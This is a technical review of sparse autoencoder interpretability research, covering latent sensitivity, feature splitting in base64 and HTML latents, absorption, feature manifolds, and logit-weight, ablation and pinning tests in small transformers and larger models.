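A proxy works for very few latents, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without proxies or labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it. They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 2,061 met their conditions for the test.

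Most of these latents scored well, but some with a clear meaning did not. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether poor passages explained the failures, the researchers had human judges compare 62 passages that had not activated their latent with that latent's real examples. The judges, who did not know where each passage came from, called 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

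Tian and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. These averages exclude latents that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and latents that often became inactive when the researchers shortened their examples. Together, these exclusions removed 51% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

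This test is also easier to pass than Anthropic's 2024 test. It measures whether a latent responds reliably to text like its own examples, and those examples never include the parts of a concept that the latent misses. A/1/3450 could score very well despite its gap on "al-", since any new Arabic passage would contain plenty of other tokens that activate it. Likewise, a brain-science latent could score well even if it were inactive on most neuroscience text.

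Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested paraphrases instead. They trained TopK dictionaries, in which only the k highest-scoring latents can be active on an input, on the 2019 model GPT-2. They measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. As they raised the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 and k from 32 to 128, this sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

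To separate the two changes, they trained every combination of three sizes and three values of k. Dictionary size made almost no difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497. This happened because many latents have nearly equal scores around the cutoff when k is large, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Paraphrasing the text moved one rare latent from 128th place, just inside the cutoff, to 155th. Training the dictionary to preserve the order near the cutoff raised the sensitivity of rare latents on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555. The same training helped only slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on a Gemma model.

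These results seem to conflict with other work. Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity in dictionaries with more active latents, and so did Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also found that specificity fell. Huang and colleagues saw sensitivity decline mainly in rare latents and only in dictionaries with a fixed cutoff, so average sensitivity could well rise across a different set of latents and in other kinds of dictionary. Their "rare" latents were active on 0.5% to 5% of samples, which probably excludes anything as rare as Arabic script in the Pile.

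Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, translated 300 sentences and examined latents in Gemma-3-27B whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". Each latent had to be active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, these latents were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian versions. The selection favours English and Russian, so this difference is an upper estimate. At the same layer, the latents were inactive on Serbian text in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters, which the selection cannot explain. Karne notes that a more general latent may be active in place of the inactive one, but the study did not test this.

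One extra word can be enough to deactivate a latent. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel", then added up to five compatible adjectives in front of it, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of those latents became inactive, and the share grew with each adjective.

Part of the cause may be absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that is active on only seven of ten such words because the other three have their own latents. Training favours this arrangement because it keeps fewer latents active. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause. In the middle layers,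 about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model had therefore represented the information, but a monitor that read only the later layer would have missed it.

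## One concept spread over several latents: base64 and HTML

The smallest dictionary for the one-layer transformer, A/0, has 512 latents. Only one, A/0/45, is related to base64, and it seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary A/1 has three base64 latents, and the 16,384-latent dictionary A/2 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this splitting. Since all three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, the number of latents for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Even an accurate study of one latent can therefore cover only a fraction of the concept.

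### The three base64 latents

A/1/2357, whose correlation with the base64 proxy was only 0.38, is active mainly on letters. It is inactive on single digits inside base64 strings, where A/1/2364 is active. The two latents have similar logit weights, which approximate how much an active latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The main difference is that A/1/2364 has much lower weights for tokens made of digits.

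Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits, so that Bq89mp is split into Bq, 89 and mp. A single-digit token therefore shows that the next character is not a digit. Ruling out the ten digits raises the chance of each remaining character in a random base64 string from 1/64 to 1/54, which lowers the loss on that character by ln(64/54), or about 0.17. A single latent for all of base64 could not capture this, because it would raise the probability of the same tokens after a digit as after a letter.

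The third latent, A/1/1544, at first seemed to follow no rule. The clue was that it responds particularly to the token ICAgICAg. Base64 writes every three bytes, or 24 bits, as four characters of six bits each. Each character stands for its position in a fixed alphabet, which runs from A–Z (0 to 25) through a–z (26 to 51) and the digits to + and /. The first half of the token decodes as follows:

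| Character | I | C | A | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |

Regrouped into bytes, these bits are 00100000 repeated three times. Each byte is the number 32, which stands for a space in ASCII, the standard code for basic English characters. ICAg therefore encodes three spaces, and ICAgICAg encodes six.

This suggested that A/1/1544 responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text. To check, the team decoded the passages that most activated each of the three latents. Base64 is decoded in groups of four characters, and a passage can start in the middle of a group, so they searched each passage for the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. Once decoded, the top passages for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable text, but those for the other two latents did not.

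Choosing the best substring makes it easier to find text, but the team did this for all three latents. Random data would also rarely pass. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so the chance that twelve random bytes are all printable is about 7 in a million. The check covers only the strongest examples, so it doesn't show what the latent does when it is weakly active. Still, a property this unlikely to arise by chance is much better evidence than the loose themes people see in the top examples for random directions.

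The finding does not imply that the model decodes base64, since the model could rely on patterns in the encoded characters. For example, every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so the first character in each group of four must come from the first half of the base64 alphabet (A–Z or a–f). The model could also pick up common fragments such as ICAg.

Nobody had been looking for this distinction. A proxy can test only a concept that a researcher has already thought of, and the base64 proxy scores encoded text and encoded images the same way. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a small dictionary to find the broad categories and then a larger one to study the distinctions within them.

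### Four latents that trace out HTML

In A/0, four latents together follow the structure of a simple web page. HTML marks up a page with tags such as `<div>`, and each latent is active on one part of the pattern and makes the next part more likely:

| Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|
| `<` at the start of a tag (A/0/20) | A tag name, such as `div` |
| The tag name (A/0/0) | `>` |
| `>` | A line break and tabs |
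| The line break and tabs | `<` |

This cycle typically produces text like `<div>\n\t\t<span>`, where `\n` is a line break and `\t` a tab. Bricken and colleagues compare such groups of latents to finite state automata, which are machines that move between a few states according to fixed rules.

The group is not a circuit in the usual sense, where one component's output feeds into another inside the network. In the one-layer model, the output of the MLP layer goes only to the scores for the next token, so a latent can influence latents on later tokens only by changing which token the model writes. When the model reads an existing web page, a latent has no such influence, because the page already contains the next token. The third latent would be active on the `>` even if someone had set the second to zero.

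Each of these latents helps predict the next token, and they form a cycle because HTML has that structure, not because the model learned them to work together. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could be different, because a model trained on the results of its own writing might develop latents that are adapted to each other through the tokens they produce.

The account leaves out a lot of ordinary HTML. After the name of a link tag, the model may write `href`, which introduces the link's address. The four latents do not describe the equals sign, quotation marks and address that must then come before the `>`. In A/1, where the same latents split further, the diagram would be much more complicated.

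Other groups are smaller. A base64 latent raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA, which activate it again, so it forms a cycle by itself. Two latents alternate in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with A/0/207 active on the capitals and A/0/358 on the underscores. Two more alternate in Tamil, where the tokenizer splits the letter ண into \xe0\xae and \xa3. The Hebrew latents A/1/416 and A/1/1016 probably work in the same way.

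### Absorption

When a latent splits by a clear rule, a better label solves the problem. "Letters in base64" describes A/1/2357 well, and the digits it misses are easy to find in A/1/2364. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies absorption, which leaves gaps that follow no such rule.

"A is for Absorption" examines whether dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have latents for the first letter of a word, a property for which the right answer is always known. It compares the latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it was inactive on the word "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was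 active instead.

Chanin and colleagues first compared latent 1085's direction with the probe's "starts with S" direction to test whether the two latents do separate jobs and one of them had failed. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

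They then gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete, and measured how far the score of the correct letter exceeded the average score of the others. Ablating latent 1085 (setting it to zero) on "short" reduced this margin far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating what remained had no significant effect. The model was therefore using spelling information from a latent that appears to be about a single word.

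A small example shows how much absorption can lower the penalty on activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower as long as the general "starts with S" latent stays off on "short". The combined latent never adds the S direction where it doesn't belong, because "short" always starts with S.

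Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the four properties occurred independently, a dictionary of four latents recovered them perfectly. When one property occurred only together with another, the latent for the general property stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The prefix "al-" meets the same condition because it always counts as Arabic script, but a similar experiment would be needed to show that absorption caused the Arabic latent's gap there.

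They also defined an absorption rate, which is the share of the probe's correctly classified words that show absorption. A word counts only if all the main first-letter latents are inactive and a single other latent points partly along the probe direction and has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents together replace the main one or where the main latent is only weakly active. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token. They still found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including those for small Qwen and Llama models.

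Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to about 65,000 improved reconstruction for every kind of autoencoder but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka kind, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that penalize activity on each sample separately, and reports that penalizing inconsistency across samples reduces both splitting and absorption.

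A general latent can also replace several specific ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, whose members share a direction and each have a part of their own. Suppose k members are present at once, each with its own part of size α, and every active latent adds a penalty of λ. Separate latents add a total penalty of kλ. One latent for the shared direction adds only λ but leaves an error of kα², so its total is lower when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α at 0.5 and two members present, this threshold is 0.5, so a larger λ would favour a single fruit latent and a smaller λ would favour separate latents. In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings tested.

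### Whether there is a true set of latents

Splitting would be less troubling if larger dictionaries gave steadily better approximations of one fixed set of features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", often in clusters with similar directions, and that a smaller dictionary would represent roughly the same features with broader latents. On this view, A/0/45 summarizes the finer base64 latents, and the choice of dictionary size matters less than one might think.

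Their examples fit this picture fairly well. A/0/341 is active on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In A/2, a latent for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The finer latents therefore differ in what they predict as well as in where they are active. But the team also found that latents from a smaller dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so the relationship between the dictionaries is not a simple tree.

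In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture more directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be broken into smaller parts). They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and also used two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. They found many latents of both kinds. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-latent dictionary has no similar latent. On text where this latent was active,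 the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error differed less, at 2.52 compared with 2.23.

That result alone is compatible with the conjecture, since nobody expected a small dictionary to be complete. The result on atomicity is more damaging. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

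The sparsity penalty that leads to absorption also explains why larger dictionaries might contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, but two latents must be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active, which lowers the penalty even if colour and shape are unrelated. A larger dictionary has room for all nine, so increasing a dictionary's size can move its latents further from the features the network represents separately.

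It is less clear how much of a latent is a compound. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be missing. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder whose size somebody had to choose, and its own latents need not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify canonical units, and that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

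A model might also have a reason to use compounds itself. Bricken and colleagues argue that if it represented "the" and physics separately, its next-token scores would be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. A separate unit for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. They expected the penalty to create some artificial compounds but thought the model really does contain others. Decomposing a direction can't distinguish the artificial compounds from the real ones. That would require comparing a compound's effect on the output with the combined effects of its parts.

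### Properties that vary continuously

Some concepts may have no natural division into latents. Years, temperatures and colours vary gradually, and a network can represent their values as points on a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. A circle, for example, can be divided into ten arcs or a hundred, and neither number is more correct. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such structures could explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

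In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found this kind of division in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Most dictionaries they trained had some latents for the last digit of a year, which were active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. For days of the week, different latents covered different regions of the representation. Rebuilding these structures took considerably more latents than the structures have dimensions, and many of the latents overlapped. A study of a single year latent could correctly describe when it is active without revealing that it belongs to a representation of time.

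Finding the rest of the group is difficult. For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each concept and tested five ways of recovering the groups. Comparing the latents' directions failed, while two measures of how often latents are active together worked best. This was a small test, but it matters for work on splitting, which often finds related latents by comparing their directions. A latent whose direction looks new might cover another part of a curve that the smaller dictionary already represents.

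A large dictionary could also waste most of its latents on such curves. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated training as a choice between dividing a common manifold more finely and representing another rare property. In one simulation, 100 million latents represented only 3 million properties. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common property is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of properties found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the size of the dictionary. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many properties.

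Their other experiments were more reassuring. When they varied the strength of a property as well as its position, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also looked for large groups of nearly identical directions in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few. The latents for years and days show that real dictionaries divide up some manifolds, but they don't show that this uses most of the dictionaries' capacity.

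### When two latents count as the same

To say that A/0/45 became three latents, we need a way to decide which latents correspond. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: whether two latents have similar directions, whether they are active on the same tokens, and whether removing them changes the output in similar ways. These measures can disagree completely. For example, two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

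Splitting naturally produces such disagreements. In an idealized split, the new latents keep the old latent's direction and divide its tokens among themselves. The activation similarity between the old latent and a new one is then the square root of the new latent's share of the old latent's total squared activation. If A/1/2364 had 10% of A/0/45's total (an invented figure), the similarity would be only 0.32. A researcher who matched latents by activation might dismiss the pair, even though A/0/45 would be active on every token where A/1/2364 was.

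Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with two fractions. Their method matches whole dictionaries at once and distributes each latent's squared activation among its counterparts. In one example, two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's squared activation to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. The second latent therefore covers almost everything the first does, along with other things. These fractions depend on the text used, here stories about families, and do not show that the two latents have the same meaning or effect on the output.

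## Effect on the output: logit weights, ablation and pinning

A latent can be active on exactly the right text without the model using it. The autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in the neurons' outputs, including differences that have no effect later. Suppose the neurons react slightly differently to British and American spelling, but the output weights cancel the difference. A dictionary could then contain a perfectly specific latent for British spelling that never changes a prediction.

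Bricken and colleagues measured how each latent affects the scores for the next token. These measurements provide new evidence because the autoencoder's training didn't use those scores. The team first calculated each latent's effect from the model's weights, then removed the latent, then held it at a high value.

### Logit weights

A latent's logit weight for a token is approximately how much one unit of the latent's activation adds to the token's score, or logit. For latent i, the weights for the whole vocabulary are

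vᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

The direction dᵢ has 512 entries, one per neuron. The MLP layer's output weights, W_down, turn these into 128 numbers, the width of this model's residual stream. Then π subtracts their mean and L rescales them, which stands in for the final layer normalization. W_unembed turns the result into one logit weight per token. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted each latent's logit weights to make their median zero.

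Layer normalization is the only approximate step. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains that one can fold the normalization's mean subtraction and learned parameters into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides by the standard deviation of the residual stream, which differs from token to token, so a fixed matrix like L can only approximate it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalization from every GPT-2 model. The largest model's loss rose by only 0.03, and each component's direct effect on the scores could then be calculated exactly.

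For the Arabic latent, A/1/3450, a histogram of the logit weights has a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller peak appears to consist of Arabic characters and bytes used to encode them, especially \xd8 and \xd9, which are the first bytes of many Arabic letters. The latent so raises the scores of one distinct group of tokens and has comparatively little effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

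### From a weight to a probability

Suppose, for example, that the latent has an activation of 5 and a logit weight of 0.6 for every Arabic token and 0 for every other token. It then adds 3 to the score of each Arabic token, which multiplies the odds that the next token is Arabic by e³, or about 20.

| Next token | Probability without the latent | Probability with the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Any Arabic token | 30% | 89.6% |
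| Full stop | 10% | 1.5% |
| Anything else | 60% | 8.9% |

The same weight can also have almost no effect. With an activation of 0.1, the latent would add only 0.06 to the scores and raise the Arabic share from 30% to 31.3%. If the chance of an Arabic token without the latent were one in a million, adding 3 to the scores would raise it to only about 20 in a million.

Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could overstate a latent's effect:

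1. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations.
2. The latent might be active only where other latents make the same tokens extremely unlikely.
3. The approximation of layer normalization might be poor.

### Ablation

To check for these problems, the team ablated the latent. They ran the model on a passage up to the MLP layer, replaced the neurons' outputs x on every token with

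x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

and let the model finish as usual. They subtracted the latent from the original outputs and not from the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't affect the comparison. Then they recorded how the log-probability of each token that actually came next had changed.

In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the tokens in Arabic script but better at predicting the full stop. Ablation had similar but smaller effects in passages where the latent was about half as active. The only tokens the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

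The punctuation result is expected from a latent that promotes Arabic characters, because probabilities must add up to 100%. In the example above, the latent cuts the chance of a full stop from 10% to 1.5% without lowering the full stop's score. If the sentence does end there, the model would have predicted the full stop better without the latent.

Ablation addresses all three concerns because it doesn't use the logit weights. It uses real activations, allows the rest of the model to outweigh the latent, and includes the model's actual layer normalization. If any of the three problems had been serious, removing the latent would have changed little or changed the wrong tokens. However, the team presented the results as colour-coded sample passages, which are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its typical size.

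### Pinning

Ablation shows what the latent contributes where it is already active, while pinning tests whether activating it is enough to produce Arabic. The team gave the model the prefix 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10, which has an obvious continuation even for such a weak model. They set A/1/3450 to its maximum observed value and sampled new continuations. They report that text generated with a pinned latent matches their interpretation of it, which here means Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues later used the same method, which they called clamping, on the Golden Gate Bridge and code-error latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

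In a one-layer model, the result of pinning partly follows from the logit weights, because pinning adds the same large multiple of those weights to the scores at every step. If the Arabic weights are the largest, text in Arabic script is the expected result. The test mainly shows that the effect is strong enough to override a confident prediction. If the chance of an Arabic token after the list of numbers were one in a million, the latent would have to add 13.8 to the Arabic scores to raise that chance to 50%. With the invented weight of 0.6, that requires an activation of 23. Pinning can't show that the model relies on the latent when it reads ordinary Arabic, so ablation is better evidence that the model uses it.

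### How the four latents differ

The DNA latent, A/1/2937, has the simplest logit weights. Its top tokens are all combinations of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. The Hebrew latent, A/1/416, has a second peak in its logit weights, as the Arabic latent does. This peak is made up of Hebrew characters and parts of characters, such as the byte \xd7.

The base64 latent, A/1/2357, also has a second peak, but the transition from ordinary-text tokens to base64 tokens is gradual. Bricken and colleagues give the example of "fr", which is plausible in base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French. The model already gives "fr" some probability for that reason, so it should limit any further increase.

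A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose every two-character token has a chance of 1/4,096 in base64, and the rest of the model predicts each token at its overall frequency. If "fr" makes up one token in 10,000, its score needs to rise by only ln(10,000/4,096), or about 0.9. If "zf" makes up one token in ten million, its score needs to rise by 7.8. Most tokens lie between these extremes, because any string of English letters could appear in base64, whereas a token that contains Arabic letters almost never occurs outside Arabic script.

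These latents were convenient choices, so the team also tested the rest of the dictionary. They gave Claude a description of each latent and asked whether the latent should promote particular tokens. Half the tokens had high logit weights and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A typical latent's effect is therefore related to its description, but much less clearly than for the four chosen latents.

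### Interference weights

The large peak at zero has some width because most tokens have small positive or negative logit weights that don't fit the latent's meaning. Bricken and colleagues attribute these weights to interference. The effects of 4,096 latents on the whole vocabulary must all pass through 128 numbers, so the model cannot set each weight separately. Giving a latent the right effect on Arabic tokens also gives it small, accidental effects on unrelated ones.

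Comparing the two transformers supports this explanation. The most similar latent in the second transformer, B/1/1334, is active on nearly the same tokens as A/1/3450, with a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Arabic tokens have high logit weights in both models, while the weights in the central peak are largely unrelated, as expected if they are accidents of random initialization.

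The latents in an even more extreme pair, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, are both active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The only token with a high weight in both is the full stop that follows "pone". Training would do little to correct the weights of other tokens if those tokens are already implausible after "pone".

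Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in a model that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions. The histogram of its weights resembled the one for the Hebrew latent. When they retrained the model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights were unrelated. The gradual transition in base64 was harder to reproduce and required a more complicated model. There, useful and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them. They describe their results as very preliminary.

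*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found harmful interference in a trained language model. The model was a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, and the latents came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. One latent responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest logit weights are for Arabic tokens, so a researcher who used only those weights would label it badly wrong. For a Chinese latent in the same dictionary, the largest weights are for the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these do improve the model's predictions.

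A large logit weight therefore needs to be checked against real text. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities in practice. Sorting by this estimate moved the Arabic tokens down the list for the European latent, although some harmful weights stayed near the top. Bricken and colleagues used a measure that needs less compute. They multiplied the latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next, so tokens that never follow the latent contribute nothing.

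### Why deeper models are harder

In the one-layer model, a latent's only effect is a direct one on the next-token scores. In a deep model, later layers also transform its contribution and pass it between tokens, so logit weights describe only the part that goes straight to the output.

How much logit weights reveal depends on the layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted latents whose top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and whose effect was concentrated on few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers met these conditions, but more than half did in the last layer. Ablation confirmed the predictions for latents that met the conditions. Removing one changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents that did not meet them.

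Other latents act mainly on attention, which logit weights cannot show. Liu and Deng identified latents that should strongly affect where a head in the next layer attends. Removing one typically changed that head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable latent.

The text that activates a latent is also a poorer guide to its effect than in the one-layer model, where Bricken and colleagues could interpret every latent they found both by the text it responds to and by its effect on the next token. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both.

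Ablation can understate what a latent does in a deep model. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The paper explains that other latents may carry the same information and that the model can recover it from other tokens, so it relied on steering instead.

Steering can overstate a latent's role. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model doesn't know. Steering strongly with it raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then changed the latent only on the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the value reached by the published steering, which was higher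 than any they had observed in normal use, raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped the latent's values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known name reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in how often the model declined to answer. The reverse swap removed 7% of it, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. The same kind of test can detect latents that a model does use. In another small model, swapping the values of 147 latents for subject–verb agreement reproduced or removed about 95% of the difference.

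Pinning the Arabic latent partly avoids this problem, because the value came from real text, though not from text that followed a list of numbers. Even with natural values, the results can depend on the direction of the swap. For a Llama direction separating known from unknown names, copying in the "unknown" value reproduced 89% of the difference, while removing it eliminated only 7%. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for the removal, in which case the 7% would understate how much the model normally uses the direction.

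## Whether the latent is only a neuron, a pattern in the data or an accident of training

A latent can respond to the right text and change the output as expected, yet still be a smaller discovery than it seems. It might copy a neuron that researchers could have inspected without a sparse autoencoder, reflect regularities in the text that even an untrained network would preserve, or appear in only one training run. Bricken and colleagues tested their latents for each possibility, but later work has weakened some of their conclusions.

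### Comparing latents with neurons

If the Arabic latent, A/1/3450, were a copy of a neuron, that neuron's strongest examples should be in Arabic. The team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron and found only one neuron with any Arabic script, and its examples were one in Arabic, eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic.

The latent's direction doesn't look like a single neuron either. A copy of one neuron would have one coefficient close to 1 and the rest close to 0, but this direction has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest are negative. These neurons never output negative numbers, so a negative coefficient can only cancel part of what other latents or the offset contribute to that neuron. A random direction across 512 neurons would have about 12 coefficients that large, so the latent's direction is more concentrated than a random one but still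 involves many neurons.

Coefficients can mislead because neurons differ in scale, and in earlier experiments the team had occasionally missed a similar neuron by relying on them. The team therefore also looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's over about 40 million examples. For the Arabic latent this was A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. The neuron's top logit weights include many Russian and Korean tokens, while its weights for Arabic tokens are barely positive on average and sometimes negative.

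The same neuron is the best match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are good candidates for sharing a neuron, because a piece of text is rarely in two of them at once. The best match for the base64 latent is A/neurons/470, with a correlation of 0.18. That neuron also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. DNA makes up a tiny part of what activates the neuron that best matches the DNA latent.

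These low correlations rule out copying, but the neurons could still detect the concept. By the approximation √(specificity × sensitivity), a neuron that was active on every base64 token, and on 30 times as many other tokens, would have a correlation of √(1/31), or 0.18, with a perfect base64 latent. Its activation alone would be weak evidence of base64, as we would expect if the layer stored base64 in superposition.

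Templeton and colleagues made the same comparison for a random sample of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, using every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The team inspected the best-matching neurons for some of these latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

A cutoff of 0.3 is generous, however, because it is around a thousand times the correlation of about 0.0003 that two unrelated units would typically have over ten million tokens. A neuron could reach it by being active on all of a latent's tokens and on ten times as many others. The 82% figure therefore shows that most latents are not copies of neurons, but not how much individual neurons reveal about the same concepts. The other 18% of latents each have a neuron whose correlation with them is above 0.3.

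### The return to neurons

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the Arabic latent would be "effectively invisible" to anyone studying the model through its neurons. They also had a rater score latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12.

Cammarata argues that such results misled the field about neurons in general. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them became interpretable after later improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data. On this account, neurons in a network that has too few of them cover broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Neurons also start to detect related things during training. One that detected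 the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

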